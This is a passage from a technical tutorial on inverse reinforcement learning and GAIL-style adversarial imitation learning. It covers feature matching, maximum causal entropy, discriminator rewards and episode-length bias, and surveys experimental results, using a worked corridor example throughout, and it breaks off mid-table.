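Abbeel and Ng have a more modest goal: to find a policy that does as well as the expert, whether or not they recover the true reward. They assume that the true reward is w*·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and w* is a list of unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For driving, the features might include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane.

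The return of a policy is then w*·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's expected discounted count of each feature:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

If the learner's counts are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w*·μ(π_E) − w*·μ(π)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε

This holds for every allowed w*, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true one. Similarly, matching occupancy measures perfectly makes the imitation gap zero for any reward. Matching k feature counts is easier than matching the whole occupancy measure, but the guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in those k features.

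The algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning on the reward w·φ, add the resulting policy to the list, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the corridor has a single feature, [in cell 4], which is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. If the first policy always steps left, its count is 0. The expert's count is 7.29, so step 2 sets w = 1, with a margin of 7.29. Reinforcement learning on that reward finds a policy that always moves right. Its count is also 7.29, so the margin falls to 0 and the algorithm stops.

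In general the algorithm ends with a list of policies. A person can pick one, or the agent can choose one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average counts close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²), up to a logarithm. To reach this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

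demonstrations. Neither number depends on how many states there are, whereas the worst-case bound of Rajaraman and colleagues for imitation without features grows in proportion to it. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, a grid had 16,384 cells but only 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells.

This benefit depends on having the right features. The corridor's runner, which always runs right, has the same count of 7.29 as the expert, so the algorithm could return the runner even though its true imitation gap is 2. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error per step. Here that error is the missing penalty of 0.2.

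### Maximum causal entropy

Different policies can also have the same feature counts. A demonstrator in the corridor might have a count of 3.645, half the maximum. One policy with that count goes straight to cell 4 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays in cell 1 for the whole episode. Another takes slightly longer than necessary to reach cell 4 in every episode. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random policy that matches the counts, so that it adds no regularity the demonstrations don't support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this approach the most popular formulation of IRL.

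The measure of randomness is the causal entropy

H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

and the problem is to maximize H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ(π_E). The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give each mismatch a price, which turns the objective into

H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E))

The prices w play the part of reward weights. For any fixed w, the best policy maximizes the return from the reward w·φ plus a bonus for acting at random. Gleave and Toyer show that it satisfies a softened Bellman equation:

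Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This is the "soft-optimal" behavior mentioned earlier.

It remains to find the right w. One way is to choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. The gradient of that probability takes four steps to derive:

1. The discounted log-probability of the expert's actions is L = E_E[Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)], where E_E is an average over the expert's episodes. By the formula for π, this equals E_E[Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ))].
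2. Replace each Q with r plus the discounted value of the next state. Every V except the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. This leaves L = E_E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − V(s₀).
3. The derivative of V(s) with respect to the reward's parameters is the average of the derivatives of Q(s, a), weighted by π(a | s). Each of those is the derivative of r plus γ times the derivative of the next V. Unrolling this over time gives ∇V(s₀) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)], an average over the current policy's own episodes.
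4. Therefore ∇L = E_E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)].

The gradient is the expert's expected reward gradient minus the current policy's. An update raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the policy and lowers it where the policy goes more often. If the reward is linear, ∇r is φ, so the gradient is μ(π_E) − μ(π) and reaches zero when the feature counts match. The same formula works when r is a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum entropy argument no longer applies then, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

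Apart from the discount, L is the log loss of behavioral cloning with its sign reversed. But this method can produce only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the chosen class, while cloning can produce any policy its network can represent.

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Ziebart's first version, from 2008, maximized the entropy of whole episodes, which also includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer explain that this makes the modeled expert take risks. Suppose a safe route always earns 1, and a shortcut earns 5 half the time and loses 100 otherwise. The 2008 model weights each episode by its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its return, so a successful shortcut has weight 0.5 × e⁵ ≈ 74 and the safe route has weight e ≈ 2.7. Under this model, an expert would take the shortcut and succeed about 96%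 of the time, although the shortcut loses 47.5 on average. The two versions agree in a deterministic environment such as the corridor.

### Fitting one weight in the corridor

Let the reward be r = w·[in cell 4]. The expert's discounted count is 7.29. Suppose the current policy is the earlier learner that steps left 10% of the time and has a count of 6.22. The gradient is 7.29 − 6.22 = 1.07, so a step size of 0.1 raises w by 0.107.

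The full method recomputes the soft-optimal policy after every update. Solving the softened Bellman equations for several values of w gives:

| w | Chance of moving right, from the lowest cell to the highest | Discounted count in cell 4 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% in every cell | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 80% to 93% | 5.88 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 89% to 99% | 6.70 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 99% to almost 100% | 7.24 | 0.05 |

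The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. The highest possible count is 7.29, and only a policy that always moves right reaches it. A soft-optimal policy with a finite w always has some chance of stepping left, so its count stays below 7.29 and w keeps rising, so w has no finite optimum when the expert is deterministic. In practice the experimenter stops training or adds a penalty on large weights, and that choice sets the size of the learned reward. A less consistent demonstrator would give a finite w. If the demonstrator's count were 6.70, for example, the fit would stop at w = 2.

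Walking and running lead to the same cells, so they earn the same learned reward for every value of w, and the soft-optimal policy chooses them equally often. As w grows, the policy comes closer to always moving right, but it still runs on half its steps. Its true return approaches 7.29 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 6.29, which is 1 below the expert's. Behavioral cloning would avoid this loss, because every recorded action is "walk right".

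Adding a second feature that counts runs would fix the behavior. At w = 0 the policy runs on a third of its steps, for a count of 3.33, while the expert's count is 0. The gradient for the new weight is therefore −3.33, and the weight falls. Because the expert never runs, this weight has no finite optimum either. The learned reward would correctly penalize running, but the method could not recover the true penalty of 0.2.

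### Reinforcement learning inside reward fitting

The second half of the gradient depends on the policy that is soft-optimal for the current reward, and that policy changes whenever the reward does. The basic method therefore solves a full reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop before each adjustment to the reward in the outer loop. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same structure.

The inner level takes most of the computation. Rawat and Rust estimate that one sweep of value iteration, a standard way to solve the Bellman equation, takes about |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For a grid of 16,384 cells with four actions, this is about a billion operations per sweep, unless the program exploits the fact that each cell leads to only a few others. Solving the equation takes many sweeps, and it must be solved many times to fit the reward.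 The classic maximum-entropy algorithm also requires known dynamics and a complete list of states.

Many later methods do less computation at the inner level. Guided Cost Learning (2016) uses a neural network for the reward and runs only a few steps of reinforcement learning between reward updates. It reweights its sampled episodes to correct for the partly trained policy. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 method, ML-IRL, that alternates one policy improvement with one reward update. ML-IRL is still guaranteed to converge.

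*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) studies a class of two-level problems that includes IRL. Its algorithm updates both levels in one loop. If the policy keeps a fixed bonus for randomness, which makes it soft-optimal, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach accuracy ε with on the order of ε⁻³ samples. If the bonus shrinks to zero so that the policy becomes optimal in the ordinary sense, the bound rises to ε⁻¹⁰. Soft-optimality is therefore convenient for computation as well as for modeling imperfect people.

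An estimator published in 1993 by the economists Hotz and Miller avoids the loop by first fitting the expert's policy directly from the data, much as cloning does. As Rawat and Rust explain, if the reward is linear in k known features, the fitted policy lets the program compute the future feature counts after each action once, by solving k + 1 systems of linear equations. The program can then choose the weights without solving the decision problem again. However, errors in the fitted policy carry over into the reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a method with a similar goal that uses modern generative models. The method fits a diffusion policy, extracts a signal about the reward directly from the demonstrations, and trains each component only once.

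With enough engineering, IRL can handle very large problems. Google Maps used it to learn what travelers want from a route, fitting a reward with 360 million parameters to data from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%, and they believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

### How rational must the expert be?

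Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the expert is exactly optimal. If the expert in the corridor stepped left even once in cell 2, the condition would rule out "1 in cell 4", since stepping left there is a mistake under that reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't need this assumption. Their learner does about as well as the expert by the true reward, however good or bad the expert is. But we can then infer little from its weights about what the expert wanted.

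Maximum causal entropy IRL allows the expert to make mistakes, provided that they follow a pattern. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) describes a closely related and common model, the Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). With β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows they approach perfect rationality. Q is the value of the action if the expert acts optimally afterwards, whereas the maximum-entropy model accounts for randomness in the expert's future actions. In both models, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than mistakes that lose little. In the corridor with w = 2, the maximum-entropy expert steps left 11% of the time in cell 1, where this wastes a single step, but only about 1.5% of the time in cell 3.

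A demonstrator whose hand slips 10% of the time in every cell does not fit this pattern. The method would still return a w between 1 and 2 that matches the count of 6.22, and the slips would count as evidence of a weak preference for cell 4. A careless expert with large rewards can behave the same way as a careful expert with small ones. In the Boltzmann model, for example, doubling every reward and halving β does not change the behavior. The size of a learned reward therefore depends on how consistent the researcher assumes the expert to be.

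Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see all their reasons. A driver who takes a slower road may have made a mistake, or may be avoiding school-run traffic that isn't in the data. If the unseen reasons have a particular statistical distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the soft-optimal ones. We can't tell from the fit to the data which explanation is right, but whether a learner should copy the driver's detours depends on the answer.

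### Which of the reward's jobs does the learned reward take over?

The inner reinforcement learning loop trains the policy on the learned reward, sometimes with an entropy bonus, and never uses the true reward.

The recovered reward specifies the task only in part, and how fully depends on the method. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses each set of reward weights to produce the next policy, and its final result may be a mixture of policies trained on different rewards. Maximum causal entropy IRL ends with a single reward, which can serve as a hypothesis about the expert's goal. That hypothesis is only as good as the features, the model of the expert's mistakes and the rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior.

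Scoring an imitator still requires the true reward. The corridor's runner has no imitation gap under the learned reward w·[in cell 4], so an experimenter who had only that reward could not detect the penalties for running.

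## Is the discriminator in GAIL a reward function?

Ho and Ermon asked why someone who wants only a policy should first spend computation inferring a reward. In GAIL, the policy instead trains on the output of the discriminator, a classifier that tries to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. This output is a reward function in the sense that reinforcement learning optimizes it. But it describes the task poorly, because it depends on how the policy currently differs from the expert and becomes constant once the two match.

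### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

GAIL rests on a theorem about maximum causal entropy IRL. Ho and Ermon work with a cost c(s, a), a reward with its sign reversed. They allow any cost function, but subtract a penalty ψ(c), the regularizer, that makes some costs less attractive than others. IRL then solves

max over c of { min over π of [−H(π) + E_π[c]] − E_E[c] − ψ(c) }

where E_π[c] is the policy's expected discounted cost and E_E[c] is the expert's. The solution is a cost that is low for the expert and high for other policies. Reinforcement learning on that cost, with the same entropy bonus, produces the final policy. The theorem identifies this policy without first finding the cost:

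1. Replace the policy with its occupancy measure ρ, unnormalized here so that the expected cost is Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a). Policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, so nothing is lost. The objective becomes L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ c(s, a) [ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)].
2. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the achievable occupancy measures form a bounded convex set. Under these conditions the maximum and the minimum can change places. The best cost and the best occupancy form a saddle point, where neither can improve while the other stays fixed.
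3. With the order reversed, the maximization over c comes first. Its value is ψ*(ρ − ρ_E), where ψ*(x) is the maximum over c of Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) − ψ(c). This function, the convex conjugate of ψ, acts as a measure of how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's.
4. Since −H is strictly convex in ρ, only one occupancy measure minimizes L for the cost that IRL found. Reinforcement learning on that cost must therefore arrive at the same policy as minimizing the distance directly.

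Running IRL and then reinforcement learning thus gives the policy that minimizes

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ − ρ_E)

If ψ is constant, the maximum over c is unbounded whenever ρ and ρ_E differ, so the occupancies have to match exactly. The problem is then to maximize entropy subject to ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every state-action pair. The costs are the dual variables of this problem, which set the penalty for violating each constraint. In the maximum-entropy method of the previous section, the reward weights were the dual variables for matching feature counts, whereas here every state-action pair has its own dual variable. Ho and Ermon describe the classic IRL algorithms as dual ascent, which repeatedly fixes the costs, solves a whole reinforcement learning problem and then adjusts the costs.

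If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, no finite rewards make the learner match it exactly, which is why the weight w in the corridor example kept rising.

### A regularizer that produces a classifier

Matching the demonstrations exactly is the wrong aim when there are only a few of them. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the data, and an exact match would prevent the learner from visiting them. The regularizer relaxes this aim, and the choice of regularizer determines which kinds of mismatch it penalizes.

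Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is one such choice. It sets ψ to zero for costs that are linear in the known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and to infinity for all others. ψ* is then the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature counts. This works in large environments, but if no cost in the permitted set explains the expert's behavior, the learner can match every count and still behave differently, as the runner in the corridor does.

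Ho and Ermon wanted a regularizer that permits almost any cost and adapts to the data. Theirs requires every cost to be negative, and averages the following penalty over the expert's state-action pairs:

g(c) = −c − ln(1 − eᶜ)

The penalty is lowest at a cost of −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. It grows without limit in both directions, as the cost approaches zero and as it becomes very negative. To find the distance this produces, substitute it into the definition of ψ*. The terms ρ_E c cancel, which leaves

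ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) = max over c of Σ [ρ(s, a) c(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a) ln(1 − e^c(s, a))]

Now write the cost as c = ln(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

max over D of Σ [ρ_E(s, a) ln D(s, a) + ρ(s, a) ln(1 − D(s, a))]

This is the log loss, with its sign reversed, of a classifier that labels the expert's pairs 1 and the learner's pairs 0. Finding the worst-case cost is therefore the same problem as training a discriminator. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero, separately for each pair, gives the best possible discriminator:

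D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ(s, a))

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that, with normalized occupancies, substituting this D back gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, minus ln 4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and ln 2 when they do not overlap. GAIL minimizes this divergence, optionally with an entropy bonus of weight λ. Other classification losses lead to other divergences in the same way.

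### The algorithm

GAIL looks for the saddle point by alternating small steps on two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the discriminator:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator to raise the average of ln D over the expert's pairs plus the average of ln(1 − D) over the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −ln(1 − D(s, a)).
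4. Take one reinforcement learning step on those rewards, then go back to step 1.

For step 4, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. GAIL takes only one such step between discriminator updates, so it avoids the computationally intensive inner loop of classic IRL.

GAIL's training scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. An image generator can learn by following the discriminator's gradient directly. GAIL can't do this because its policy acts through an environment whose dynamics the learner doesn't know, so it has to use the discriminator's output as a reward and train the policy with reinforcement learning.

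In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is instead the probability that a pair came from the learner, and the policy minimizes the cost ln D. Replacing their D with 1 − D gives the formulas above. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), most modern implementations label the expert 1, as here. Using Ho and Ermon's cost with such an implementation rewards the policy for behaving unlike the expert.

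### The discriminator in the corridor

A learner that always moves right in the corridor but runs half the time is in each cell as often as the expert. Its occupancy for walking right is half the expert's, so the best discriminator gives D = 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 for walking. The expert never runs, so D = 0 for running. The reward −ln(1 − D) is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for walking and 0 for running, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward walking.

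The single-feature version of IRL could not correct this learner because walking and running had the same learned reward. GAIL corrects it, and nobody has to supply a feature that counts runs.

The size of the correction does not depend on the true penalty, though. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.22 and the imitation gap is 1. If the penalty for each run were 5 instead of 0.2, the gap would be 25, but the divergence and the discriminator's rewards would be the same. The discriminator also gives a reward of 1.10 for walking in each cell, while the true reward is 0 in the first three cells and 1 in the last.

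The reward for the same action changes with the learner. The table also includes the earlier learner that steps left 10% of the time and a learner that fully matches the expert.

| Learner | Reward for walking right in cell 3 | Reward for walking right in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs half the time | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Steps left 10% of the time | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Always walks right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| True reward, for comparison | 0 | 1 |

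The second learner is in cell 3 more often than the expert, partly because it keeps stepping back from cell 4. Walking right in cell 3 is correct, but the learner does it more often than the expert does, so D falls to 0.38, which lowers the reward.

For the third learner, D is 1/2 on every pair that it and the expert visit. Neither ever runs or steps left, so the data no longer constrain D for those actions. If D is also 1/2 for them, every action earns a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in every cell, and every policy has a return of 6.93. Training a new agent on this final discriminator would therefore not favor walking right.

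### A training signal for the next step

Ho and Ermon call the discriminator "a local cost function", and an example shows why "local" matters. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, while the learner goes left 70% of the time. D is then about 0.42 for going left and 0.63 for going right, and the rewards are 0.54 and 0.98. A small step toward going right more often brings the learner closer to the expert. But a learner that fully optimized these rewards would always go right, which matches the expert less well than its original 70/30 split. The next discriminator would then give going left the higher reward.

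Kang most firmly rejects the idea that the discriminator is a reward function, writing that GAIL "is not a reward-recovery algorithm". For the best discriminator, ln D − ln(1 − D) equals ln(ρ_E/ρ), the log ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's, which doesn't include the true reward. Kang also shows why one can't recover a reward by fitting a value function to the final policy and then subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of each action. Matching occupancies constrains only a weighted average of the value function's errors, so a large positive error in one state can cancel a negative one in another.

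When the entropy bonus has a positive weight λ, the policy at the saddle point doesn't exactly match the expert's, and the discriminator still favors the expert's actions enough to offset the bonus for randomness. This explains the apparent conflict with Ho and Ermon's theorem, which begins with a cost that IRL recovers. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their experimental tasks, and with λ at zero, nothing keeps the discriminator from giving every state-action pair the same score.

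Economists interpret the discriminator more favorably. One of their standard methods for fitting a model is to adjust it until chosen statistics of its simulated data match those of the real data. Rawat and Rust describe a 2023 result that, with a logistic discriminator and enough data, adversarial training amounts to the version of this method with the best possible weights on the statistics. On this reading, the discriminator automates the choice of features to match, which Abbeel and Ng left to the experimenter. That explains why the discriminator can work in large environments, but it doesn't make the discriminator a description of the expert's goal.

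It is even possible to keep the discriminator and drop the reward. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, build the discriminator out of two policies: the one that generated the latest episodes, π_old, and a trainable one, π_new. For an episode τ,

D(τ) = P_new(τ) / (P_new(τ) + P_old(τ))

where each P is the probability of the episode under that policy. The transition probabilities appear in every term and cancel, so the program needs only the policies' action probabilities. By the formula for the best discriminator, D is optimal when P_new equals the expert's distribution. Training the classifier therefore trains the policy, and π_new simply takes over as the next π_old. The method still has to run the policy in the environment, but it assigns no rewards and needs no reinforcement learning step. Barde and colleagues found it competitive with the usual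 methods on a variety of tasks.

### Three forms of the reward, and a bias about episode length

Most implementations compute the reward from D in one of three ways. All three rewards increase with D, so each is higher for pairs that look more like the expert's, but they differ in sign. The table gives their values in the corridor.

| Reward | Sign | Walking, when the learner runs half the time | Running, for the same learner | Walking, after an exact match |
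|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | Never negative | 1.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| ln D | Never positive | −0.41 | −∞ | −0.69 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | Either | 0.69 | −∞ | 0 |

A real network's output never reaches 0, so its rewards stay finite. The third form is the sum of the other two and comes from AIRL, a later method whose discriminator is structured to recover a reusable reward.

Adding a constant to every reward in the corridor would not change which behavior is best, because the corridor never ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of the reward matters a great deal when the agent can end the episode. The usual code adds up rewards until the episode stops, which implicitly gives every later step a reward of zero. The agent therefore learns to prolong the episode if every reward is positive, and to end it early if every reward is negative.

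Their example has two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so its D is 1/2. The step from 2 to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never steps from 2 back to 1, so that step has D = 0.

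With the reward −ln(1 − D), these steps give rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78. The learner's detour has a higher return, about 2.44, even though this reward is supposed to produce imitation. Going back and forth forever would have a return of about 35 if the discriminator stayed fixed.

The negative form, ln D, causes the opposite problem in tasks where the agent should survive as long as possible, such as keeping a robot upright. The mixed form can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behavior from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early.

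An agent can appear to imitate the expert when the reward's bias happens to suit the task. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the agent received a reward of ln 2 per step whatever it did. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, so staying upright longer earned more reward. Without using any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

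Their remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters after the last step of an episode and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If the expert reaches the end quickly, the absorbing state looks expert-like and gets a high reward. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, where a person had demonstrated how to reach or push blocks quickly, the corrected method learned to imitate, while the original reward failed completely. However, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the remedy turns a task of finite length into an infinite one and that experimenters have to modify each environment to include the extra state.

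*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) supports the diagnosis with a much larger comparison, covering more than 500,000 trained agents and ten control tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behavior. On these tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the others without absorbing states, but its advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added.

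### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon used their nine control tasks to compare GAIL with behavioral cloning and two methods that match feature counts. Demonstration data was scarce, as each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs and most tasks had at most 25 demonstrations. The table shows some of the results, scored by the true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
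|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 14 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

On the five walking and running tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, counting the random policy's score as 0%. On Humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never got above 60%. On Ant, the methods that matched feature counts consistently did worse than a random policy.

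In Reacher, however, where an arm has to touch a target, behavioral cloning did better than GAIL with 4 and with 18 demonstrations. With 4, GAIL did worse than the random policy. Reacher was the only task where Ho and Ermon used the entropy bonus, which helped a little.

GAIL's advantage over cloning comes partly from how the demonstrations were prepared. Ho and Ermon kept only a fraction of the steps in each episode. Kostrikov and colleagues followed the same procedure, keeping every twentieth step, and explain that it is meant to make imitation harder. They report that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the episodes are complete.

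GAIL also used far more data from its own interaction with the environment than from demonstrations. With four demonstrations of Hopper, it had about 200 expert state-action pairs but collected 25 million of its own. On Humanoid it collected 75 million. The experts had needed about as much practice, so the discriminator removed the need to design a reward but did not reduce the interaction required. Later methods needed less. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, for example, stores old experience and trains both the discriminator and the policy on it, which cut the interaction by a factor of about ten on average.

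### A correct ranking and a poor player

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) separates what a discriminator has learned from how well it trains a policy. It applies standard imitation methods to Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move pegs and knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The policies trained in a simulator of a physical robot that plays the game.

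GAIL's training looked stable, but the policy played badly, drifting passively toward the center of the board. Playing against itself, it scored 0.116 goals per episode, barely more than a cloned policy's 0.102. Its peg ended up in a goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for the cloned policy.

To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took the expert's data and varied only the distance between the peg and the ball. The discriminator's score, D, fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0). Staying near the ball is sensible to reward, and Sohm and colleagues had included it in the hand-written reward that trained the expert. But D varied only between 0.50 and 0.52. With the reward −ln(1 − D), being close to the ball rather than far from it would add about 0.05 per step to the 0.69 that the agent would receive at any distance.

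The discriminator's output was near 1/2 because the discriminator was weak. It was right only 55% to 60% of the time, and its loss of 0.68 was close to the 0.69 that a constant output of 1/2 would give. In theory, the output is also near 1/2 when the learner has matched the expert, but this learner clearly had not.

It isn't clear that the weak signal caused the bad play. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 meters per second, while GAIL's policy could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. But if it had made full use of that difference, it should have been right nearly every time. It may have been prevented from doing so because the researchers stopped updating it whenever it recognized more than 75% of the learner's data. The GAIL results also come from a single trained policy, so the trial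 is weak evidence about GAIL in general. It is good evidence, though, that a discriminator can rank a feature correctly even when the policy trained with it is poor.

A very accurate discriminator can be just as unhelpful. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to put objects on a plate, using only recorded episodes from a better model. In an early version, the discriminator compared states and actions and soon reached 99.8% accuracy, but the policy's success rate fell slightly, from 26.2% to 25.4%. If the discriminator confidently rejects everything the learner does, D is near 0 everywhere and the reward −ln(1 − D) is as flat as when D is 1/2 everywhere. Weakening the discriminator to 70–80% accuracy didn't help either.

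The version that worked used the mixed reward ln D − ln(1 − D) and gave the discriminator only the positions of the robot's eight joints. The success rate, counting an episode as a success if the robot placed the object correctly at any point, rose to 76.6% without any task reward. The discriminator's output was a useful training signal even though it could not have described the goal, since the discriminator had no information about the object or the plate.

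Much of the improvement may have come from changes to the policy's training rather than to the discriminator. With the same discriminator settings, the success rate was 26.2% with a low policy learning rate and 68.8% with one 25 times higher. Zhu and Wang caution that these runs also differed in other ways.

### Which design choices matter?

Orsini and colleagues found that the best reward form depends on who gave the demonstrations. With absorbing states in place, the mixed form was best when the expert was a trained program, but −ln(1 − D) was better with human demonstrations. They suspect the reason is that −ln(1 − D) minimizes a bounded divergence. People pause, vary their speed and stop when they like, so the learner may be unable to match them exactly, and a bounded divergence limits the penalty for any one mismatch. This explanation is tentative because only two of the ten tasks used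 human data. Still, the finding casts doubt on the common practice of testing imitation methods only on demonstrations from programs.

Other choices often mattered more than the form of the reward. Rescaling the observations to similar ranges could greatly improve or worsen the results, depending on the task. On harder tasks, the discriminator needed regularization to keep it from memorizing the demonstrations. Regularization techniques from supervised learning often worked as well as those invented for adversarial training. Without regularization, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

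Orsini and colleagues found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy helped very little on most tasks, because the discriminator starts out random. Its first rewards are meaningless, and training on them quickly undoes what the policy learned from cloning. In 2016, Ho and Ermon had expected this starting point to make GAIL learn much faster.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a better formula for the reward. In their method, the discriminator estimates the ratio ρ_E/ρ, and a separate formula converts that ratio into a reward. A language model repeatedly combined and rewrote existing formulas as short programs. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate and judged the candidate by how closely the final policy's behavior matched the expert's. They gave up the theoretical guarantees that come with minimizing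 a known divergence, but the best formula outperformed the standard ones on tasks not used in the search and also worked with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They attribute the improvement to more informative rewards during training.

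## What replaces the reward when only the demonstrator's states are seen?

Behavioral cloning and GAIL both need the expert's actions, but many records of skilled behavior don't contain them. A cooking video shows where the cook's hands go but not the muscle commands that moved them. Learning from observation is imitation learning from records without actions. In the corridor example, the demonstration (1, walk right), (2, walk right), … becomes the state sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, …. In the lecture slides *Imitation Learning from Observation*, Stone writes this kind of demonstration as (s₀, ?), (s₁, ?), …. The cloning loss can't be computed from it because each term, −log π(a | s), requires the missing action a.

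The learner can infer the missing actions and clone them without any reward, or it can run reinforcement learning with a score for the states it reaches as the reward. Both approaches need information about what the learner's own actions do, which the demonstrations don't provide. The learner usually gets this information by practicing in the environment, though some methods use recorded experience or a simulator instead.

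In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) sort the methods into four categories. The last column of the table gives a weakness they point out in each.

| Category | What trains the policy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | A prediction loss, often on inferred actions | Errors compound, as in ordinary cloning |
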